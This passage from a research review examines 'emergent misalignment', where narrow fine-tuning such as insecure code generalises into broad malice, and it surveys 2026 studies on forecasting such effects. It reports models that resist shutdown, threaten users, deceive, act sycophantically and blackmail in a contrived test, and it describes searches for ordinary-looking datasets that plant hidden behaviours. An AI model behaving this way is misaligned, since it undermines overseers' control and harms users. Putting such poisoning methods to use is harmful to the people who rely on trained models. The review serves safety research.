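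But the similarity explanation is incomplete unless we specify what the responses have in common. An insecure file-copying function and a suggestion to hire a hitman share no words or subject. They are similar only to a model that already represents both as harmful. With that assumption, similarity explains broad malice quite well, but the explanation becomes hard to distinguish from the idea that the model has an internal feature for bad behavior. It then differs from the persona view only on whether that feature belongs to a character.

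For instruction tuning, similarity explains the limits of generalization better than its breadth. T0 did badly on instructions in an unfamiliar style, and Hewitt's math-trained model used its dataset's notation mostly on requests that looked like school problems. It is less clear how similarity explains why training on math problems would help a model with requests that look nothing like them. We would again have to say that the two are alike in some general way, such as both being requests that deserve an answer.

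### Was some surprise due anyway?

People who expect AI training to generalize in strange ways can fairly say that no single result should have astonished them, because their view rules out confident predictions. Someone who was 99 percent sure that GPT-4o would stay pleasant outside coding was making a mistake, whatever the experiment had found.

An explanation that doesn't rule out any particular result deserves little credit when one occurs. If the model becomes broadly malicious, a forecaster who gave each of 20 possible outcomes a 5 percent probability deserves a fifth as much credit as one who gave broad malice 25 percent because of an argument about training data.

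There is good evidence that small details matter. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then well behaved again.

Li and colleagues found that adding even random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change the answers. The average evilness of answers to the same question varied by about 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data didn't reliably predict these changes. A more detailed measure did better, but the researchers had to fit it using answers from the misaligned model, so no one could have used it as a warning before training.

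The control models mostly behaved normally, while very different harmful datasets produced much the same malicious behavior. If the effects of fine-tuning were highly unpredictable, we would expect the control models to behave strangely too, and the harmful datasets to produce more varied behavior.

The view also can't explain why the two results felt so different. Researchers didn't fully understand why helpfulness spread either, as T0's developers acknowledged in 2021. By 2025 the spread of helpfulness was familiar, and people can easily think they understand something because they are used to it.

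### How the accounts compare

Nobody has yet properly tested these explanations against each other. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that they make competing predictions, but the evidence for each comes from different models, data and training methods. Its researchers trained eight models on 13 datasets in the same way and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, from deception to toxic language. Models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behavior could behave badly in quite different ways, so an explanation that predicts only the rate would miss much of what happened.

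The persona view has had one relevant test that varied the pretraining data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining mixes, including one with extra material about alignment. Some were much better behaved than others before harmful fine-tuning. All four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no mix gave consistent protection. If pretraining sets the starting probability of each character, one might have expected extra good examples to help. Perhaps villains remained common enough in the rest of the text, or the harmful examples outweighed any benefit from pretraining.

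The table shows how well each account fits the evidence so far, including results that its supporters never tried to explain.

| Account | Instruction tuning | Insecure code | Educational control | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training selects a persona | Fits: a helpful character helps with most things | Fits if malice explains the code better than carelessness | Fits GPT-4o, but not Qwen2.5-14B | Fits, because characters come from pretraining |
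| Training reverses a good character | Assumes it | Explains why the model acts like a villain | No clear prediction | Fits poorly: nobody had trained a good character to reverse |
| Training erodes alignment | Assumes it | Explains the breadth better than the malice | Fits if the user's request changes what the model learns | Fits poorly: there is no alignment training to erode |
| The broad solution is easier | Plausible, but the measurements come from harmful advice | Explains the breadth, but not why malice is the easy option | Plausible: the examples require little change | Compatible, but not directly tested |
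| Behavior spreads by similarity | Explains the limits better than the breadth | Predicts which prompts are affected, but not whether malice appears | Explains why misalignment returns on similar prompts, but not why it is otherwise rare | Not tested |
| Generalization is unpredictable | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it, along with the opposite result | Allows it, along with the opposite result |

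## Can researchers predict such effects now?

The supporters of all these explanations already knew the result of the insecure-code experiment. Predicting what a model will learn from unfamiliar training data is a harder test. Researchers ran several such tests in 2026, and most of the forecasts were weak. The best ones relied on measurements of what similar training had done to other models.

### Twenty-one researchers and 64 datasets

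For *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) recruited 25 machine-learning researchers, mostly PhD students. Each participant looked at nine datasets of 150 requests and responses and chose which of eight behaviors a model would pick up from each one, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user, or answering as though it were the nineteenth century. One of the nine openly displayed its behavior as an attention check. The team excluded four participants who got it wrong, leaving 21 people and 168 predictions about 64 datasets.

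The team had found the datasets with an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior in a chosen way. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

In 63 percent of trials, the researchers chose a behavior that the dataset did cause, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Random guessing succeeded that often because, on average, about four of the eight options were correct. The team later retrained a small model on each dataset and found that every dataset caused at least one behavior besides the intended one, and they counted any behavior the dataset caused as a correct answer.

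| What counts as correct | Random guess | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behavior the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behavior | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The more generous scoring makes both sets of forecasts look better than they were. Training on 43 of the 64 datasets made the model resist shutdown, so someone who always predicted shutdown resistance would have been right about 67 percent of the time, more often than the researchers were. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, also predicted it often. On datasets meant to cause something else, about a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers were predictions of shutdown resistance. The stricter scoring avoids this problem, and under it GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly three times as well as the researchers.

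The researchers were right more often when they felt more confident, so they weren't just guessing. But their advantage over chance is uncertain because the study was small, with 95 percent intervals about 14 percentage points wide. They spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset and usually read just the ten examples shown by default.

These results don't show how well researchers can predict the effects of typical training data, because the search favored datasets whose effects AI judges failed to guess, and the team then chose 64 that covered a range of difficulty. The original insecure code would probably have been one of the easier cases. An AI judge rated it as looking much less like ordinary training data than most of the collection, and participants did best on such datasets. They beat chance by 22 points on the third that looked least like ordinary data and by 7 points on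 the third that looked most like it.

Developers have also missed such effects in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect discovered after the model's release.

### Does a theory help?

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations. The researchers trained three models towards each of 24 traits, including cooperation, narcissism and strict adherence to procedures, and measured how the other traits changed. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict the changes without seeing the results. In some runs they told it to assume a particular theory, such as the persona view, a preference for simple solutions, or the idea that traits correlate in models as they do in people.

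When Claude was given a theory, the rank correlation between its predictions and the results was between 0.21 and 0.35, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. Without a theory, it was also about 0.35. Claude presumably knew about the persona view already, so the runs without a theory don't show how well a forecaster unfamiliar with that view would predict. The correlations still suggest that telling a forecaster to think in terms of personas isn't enough to produce accurate forecasts.

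Two methods that needed no theory did much better. The first assumed that a model would change as the other two had when trained on the same data, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.71 with the actual changes. The second predicted each trait's change from its average change across all the other training runs, whatever those runs were meant to teach. It reached 0.58, so much of the change had little to do with the trait in the training data. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, this general drift closely matched the difference between the model and its base version, which suggests that the drift comes partly from erosion of earlier training.

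Other changes would have been hard to guess from common sense. Training the models to be cooperative made all three more willing to help with harmful requests and more punitive. Based on research on human personality, one would expect the opposite.

Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona view is "directionally correct" but "far from exhaustive." One of their reasons is that rewarding a trait through reinforcement learning had different side effects from training on examples of it, a difference the persona view doesn't explain.

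Before the team released its data, one member invited outsiders to submit their own forecasts. The best outside entry, called Quine, left 672 predictions blank. As megasilverfist (2026) reports in *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, it scored 0.36 if the blanks were ignored and 0.28 if they counted as predictions of no change. The highest possible score was about 0.85.

### Predicting from a model's own representations

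A model's activations may contain information that people miss about which values go together. In their study of single values, Liu and colleagues tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. They trained four base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using two training methods. They then tested the models on more than 11,000 scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions.

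To forecast the effects of this training, they first had the base model write some responses that supported a value and others that opposed it. In one method, they used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for that value, much as Arditi's team had done for refusal. If the directions for honesty and fairness were close together, they predicted that training on honesty would also make the model fairer.

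The best methods of this kind had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, which means they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how the effects ranked. Written descriptions of the values had a correlation of 0.05. The researchers put the limit for any similarity measure at about 0.89, because such a measure must give the same forecast for training on honesty and measuring fairness as for training on fairness and measuring honesty, and the real effects differ.

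Access to activations explains only part of the improvement. Forecasts also became much better when the team used an ordinary text-comparison model on sample responses instead of descriptions. This suggests that people in 2025 made their task harder by reasoning from the phrase "insecure code" instead of reading what the assistant had done to its users. But even someone who had studied the responses could have made only a weak forecast.

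### Will there be any effect at all?

Participants in the human study knew that each dataset caused at least one of the behaviors on their list. Someone assessing the insecure code in advance would first have had to decide whether it would affect anything outside coding.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for this harder problem. A forecaster receives a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make that failure more common. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the changes that harmless training causes in the same model. The benchmark measures each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer.

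The benchmark has over 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. For the main test, the researchers held back the five most capable models and some of the datasets. The failure in question became more common in about 22 percent of these test cases.

Each forecaster's score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast. Models that forecast how training would affect them scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing.

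The researchers did better by reducing each case to four numbers:

- α is how often this type of failure increased in earlier training runs.
- γ is how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards this failure.
- B is the highest value of γ for any type of failure, which measures how strongly the dataset encourages bad behavior in general.
- b is how often the model already shows this failure.

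An AI system read the dataset to estimate γ and B. The forecast probability was then

p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b

where the researchers chose the weights w to fit the results of earlier training runs. This method scored 0.801. On a version of the test with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, it was right 69.7 percent of the time.

The formula depends almost entirely on the number B, which Chen and colleagues included because research on emergent misalignment had shown that harmful data can make a model worse in general. So knowing about the 2025 result helps predict new cases, at least when combined with records of earlier training.

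Those records matter most for getting the probabilities right. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the four numbers without the weights, it ranked the cases by risk almost as well as the formula, scoring 0.785. But its probabilities were less accurate than a constant guess of 22 percent. The average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes was 0.206, compared with about 0.17 for the constant guess and 0.134 for the formula.

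This is the most encouraging result for predicting misalignment, but the benchmark is fairly artificial. The researchers wrote ten of the datasets to display particular failures and inserted bad examples into others. When they used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from a real dataset, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

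### How far a known behavior will spread

Once researchers have seen a behavior spread in several models, they can often predict how far it will spread in another. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and tested them on others. Let p be the rate of bad answers on the subject used in training, and q the rate on another subject. They found that

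Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ c + mΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. The constants c and m depend on the two subjects but were usually similar across models. When the researchers fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it typically explained 67 percent of the variation for unsafe answers and 94 percent for sycophancy.

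Nobody could have used this method for the first insecure-code experiment, because it needs earlier models to fit the line. It also requires training the new model and measuring its behavior on the original subject. The tests mostly measured spread from one kind of advice to another, such as from medicine to home repairs, which is a smaller change of subject than from writing Python code to answering questions about dinner guests.

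The effects of training on insecure code may also be less predictable than these results suggest. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes fine-tuning copies of a model, saved at different stages of pretraining, on insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly during pretraining, so no forecast based on the dataset alone could have been right about all of them. Still, the dataset usually matters a great deal. In the collection built by Ye and colleagues, 72 percent of the datasets had their intended effect in all five of the other models tested.

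Chance differences between training runs also limit how accurate forecasts can be. When Ye and colleagues retrained the same small model on 540 datasets from a later version of their collection, only 66 percent of the datasets clearly produced the intended behavior again.

Sometimes researchers can't identify the cause even after the effect has appeared. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviors in Google's Gemini that survived attempts to filter them out of the training data. For two of these, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, they removed the behavior by having a different model write the responses to a small set of prompts. Deleting those prompts didn't work. They still don't know which examples, or which features of them, pass the behavior on.

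### Was the 2025 surprise avoidable?

Researchers were surprised partly because they were mistakenly confident that the effect would stay narrow. Hewitt's team had already shown that training a base model on 374 ordinary Python snippets made it better at answering requests unrelated to code, and Qi and colleagues had shown that a few harmful examples could undo a chat model's refusals. Someone who knew this and had read the insecure code should have considered broad misalignment a serious possibility. The formula from Chen and colleagues works largely because it accounts for that possibility.

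Researchers probably failed to predict the result mostly because the task was hard. Respondents to the 2025 survey had to judge a list of possible outcomes. Participants in the human study did much the same with another 21 months of research to draw on, and they still barely beat chance. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts were only modestly accurate, with or without the persona view. If researchers in 2025 had lacked only a better theory, these forecasts should have been much better.

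The human study probably exaggerates the difficulty, though, because insecure code is more obviously harmful than a set of everyday questions. It also had no comparison group of researchers who had never heard of emergent misalignment, so it can't show how much the discovery improved people's forecasts.

The methods that work best now would have been of little use in February 2025, when there were no earlier results to learn from. A cautious researcher could have tried the experiment on a cheaper model first, but the result might have been misleading. GPT-4o mini gave misaligned answers only when asked for code, as someone expecting a narrow effect would have predicted.
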